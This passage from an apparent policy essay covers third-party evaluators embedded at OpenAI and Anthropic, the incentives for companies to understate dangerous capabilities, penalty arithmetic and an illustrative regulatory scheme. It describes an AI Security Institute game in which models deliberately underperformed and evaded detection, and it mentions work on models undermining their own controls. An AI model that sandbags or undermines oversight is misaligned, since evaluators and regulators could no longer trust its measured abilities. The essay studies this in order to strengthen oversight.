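| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may publicly question |
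| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Public reports, including the limits on its access |

Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other three assignments. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

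Critics focused on access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

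The restriction on conversations matters a great deal for concealment, because a tester who suspects that colleagues did not try hard enough may be willing to mention it informally, but much less willing if the company will hear about it first. METR had proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access as standard conditions. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but has not met Altman's promise.

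Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether monitors would notice. As ITPro and Apollo describe them, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company has rated a model's dangerous abilities correctly. SecureBio is reviewing one such rating at Anthropic, on biology, where the evidence is most doubtful. Anthropic most needs an outside check when a biological result is ambiguous, but for now SecureBio cannot publish such a result without the company's permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

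The team's small size is another limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In the summer pilot, two people found serious flaws in three weeks, but they were examining one system, while a search for understated capabilities would have to cover every important test.

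The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate, but both companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement. In an Associated Press report, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the audits would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies set out their measures in firm, public terms.

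### How well can outsiders detect an understated capability?

Outsiders who get access still have to recognise when a result is too low. In late 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute tested this with a game. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their true ability under certain conditions. Another team tried a range of methods but could not reliably tell these models from the honest ones.

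More encouragingly, the underperforming models consistently regained their full ability when the second team trained them a little further on the task. But the extra training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

The game used models that researchers had built to underperform, and models that learned to do so by themselves might be easier or harder to catch. It also provides little evidence about companies that slant their interpretation of a sound result. But it shows a difference that people often overlook between punishing deception and checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Punishing deception requires knowing why the first score was low, while checking the threshold requires only the higher score, which evaluators can get even if the reason stays unknown.

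Such tests require deep access, because outsiders usually cannot train a company's model further without its help. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call for secure facilities where third parties can test models thoroughly without exposing them to theft. They also warn that small changes in test design can produce very different results, and that evaluators must keep test materials secure so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Better measurement would make stops more accurate, and also less frequent, because safety margins could be smaller.

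### Setting the penalty

Rearranging the earlier formula gives the smallest penalty that makes honesty the cheaper choice:

F = D × (1 − q) / q.

If the stop costs a company 100 (D) and the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the penalty must be about 233 to deter hiding. The chance of catching a company that slants its reading of doubtful data may be less than 5 per cent, but even at 5 per cent the penalty has to be 1,900. No court would impose a fine of nineteen times the cost of the stop on a company that might have made an honest mistake.

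A regulator could fine companies for under-reporting a capability without having to argue about intent. If an independent retest exceeded the company's reported result by more than an agreed margin, the company would pay a fine in proportion to the gap. Polinsky and Shavell's work on strict liability suggests that this would also discourage deliberate ignorance, since not knowing would no longer be a defence. Honest companies would sometimes be fined too. To limit that, the retest should use only methods available when the company ran its own test, and the fines should be modest.

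Ordinary lawsuits may increase the penalty further. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit concerns what OpenAI's agents did, so it does not settle how a court would treat understating a capability.

### Letting someone else declare

If an independent body decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company cannot avoid a stop by interpreting its own test results favorably. Monitoring committees in clinical trials work this way, as would the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose and the outside testing in Amodei's principles for legislation.

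An audit can lose much of its benefit when the company being audited pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, the researchers chose the auditors for some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

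AI evaluation could copy all three changes. Repeating the measurements would be hardest, because two competent teams may reach different conclusions about the same model, whereas a second pollution team can take another sample from the chimney. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and many of the evaluators have worked for AI companies or hope to.

With an independent declaration, the company has new things to hide. It might give evaluators an earlier version of the model, leave out an internal experiment, or delay the tools they need. An employee, or someone with similar access, would still have to check that the evaluators had seen everything. The outside body is also biased, because its officials will face angry companies the next day if they halt a harmless model but may never learn of their mistake if they let a dangerous one through. American bank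 regulators often failed to act on banks they had already put on a watch list.

### Reporting without a stop

Anthropic's Risk Reports lower D by removing most of the consequences of a bad finding. But a frank report does not directly protect the public if everyone carries on as before.

Whether a hard stop or reporting without consequences prevents more harm depends on how people respond to the reports. Suppose companies under a hard stop declare only four in ten crossed thresholds and hide the rest. Reporting without consequences would then prevent more harm only if more than four in ten honest warnings led someone, such as a board, a regulator or the company's own staff, to stop the model. The record is too short to estimate that share. Anthropic announced its training delay 20 days after declaring its research threshold met, but the declaration may not have caused the delay. Mowshowitz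 asks who will audit the reports and how anyone would attach consequences to them.

Separating reports from penalties is harder for AI companies than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA keeps his licence, and the airline or the airport fixes the hazard. At an AI company, the organisation that makes the report is also the one that would have to stop. The company could still protect the staff who assess capabilities, who often hold shares that would lose value in a long halt. Paying those few people in cash, and letting someone outside their department set their pay, would weaken one motive for understating what a model can do.

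A law could also require something less than a stop when evaluators report a dangerous capability. For example, the company's board might have 14 days to vote on whether to proceed and to publish its reasons alongside the evaluators' opinion. This would be a small burden, so the company would have little reason to hide the capability, and the board would have to take responsibility for the decision. The board could still vote to continue every time.

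### A worked design

The following scheme combines several of these remedies. It is illustrative, and no government or company has proposed it in this form.

1. Any training run above a computing threshold starts a 60-day wait. The developer may use the new model only for testing and safety work. An agency lowers the threshold as training methods improve.
2. The agency assigns an evaluator from an approved pool and pays it from a levy on all developers. The evaluator sees the raw results, can train the model further to bring out its abilities, and can interview any employee in private.
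3. The evaluator, not the developer, declares whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Doubt counts against the developer.
4. If safeguards are missing, the developer may not use or release the model, or train a stronger one, until it completes a published list of work. It may go on selling older models.
5. The 60 days count towards any stop, provided that the developer hands over every relevant result within five days. A developer that withholds a result loses this credit and pays a fine.

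Suppose the safeguards take 100 days, each day costs 1, and the fine is 50. A candid developer has already waited 60 days, so a bad finding costs it another 40. A developer that withholds the result and is caught has to start the 100 days again and pay the fine, for a total of 150. Withholding is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 40 / 150, or 27 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under a plain hard stop.

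The chance of discovery should be higher than that. Suppose the evaluator would find the missing result 30 per cent of the time, an employee would reveal it 20 per cent of the time, and rivals or customers would expose it 10 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them brings it to light is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 50 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees and the chances therefore overlap.

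The evaluator has to make the declaration because these sums deter only deception that can be proved. If the developer interpreted its own results, it could read them generously and keep its credit unless somebody proved bad faith. If it were corrected, it would lose the same 40 as if it had admitted the capability immediately, so it would risk nothing by trying.

If one model in ten is dangerous, ten models would cost their developers 600 in waiting and 40 in further delay, while a hard stop that everyone obeyed honestly would cost only 100. Waiting would hurt each company less if its rivals had to wait too, but a national law can't make foreign developers wait.

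The evaluator would also face the grey zone. Anthropic could not settle a question about Claude Opus 4's biological risk in nine months, and the evaluator would be unlikely to settle a similar one in 60 days. Since doubt counts against the developer, the evaluator might have to restrict nearly every frontier model. If lawmakers reversed that rule, the evaluator could rarely restrict any.

The scheme fails in the case that worried Karnofsky. If the missing safeguards would take 700 days, a candid developer would lose another 640, while one that withheld the result and was caught would lose 750. Withholding would then lose the developer fewer days on average unless the chance of discovery was above 85 per cent. The fine of 50 days is too small for a stop of that length. At a 50 per cent chance of discovery, it would have to exceed 580 days to make disclosure the better choice, and the developer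 would still have a strong reason to fight the evaluator's finding in court.
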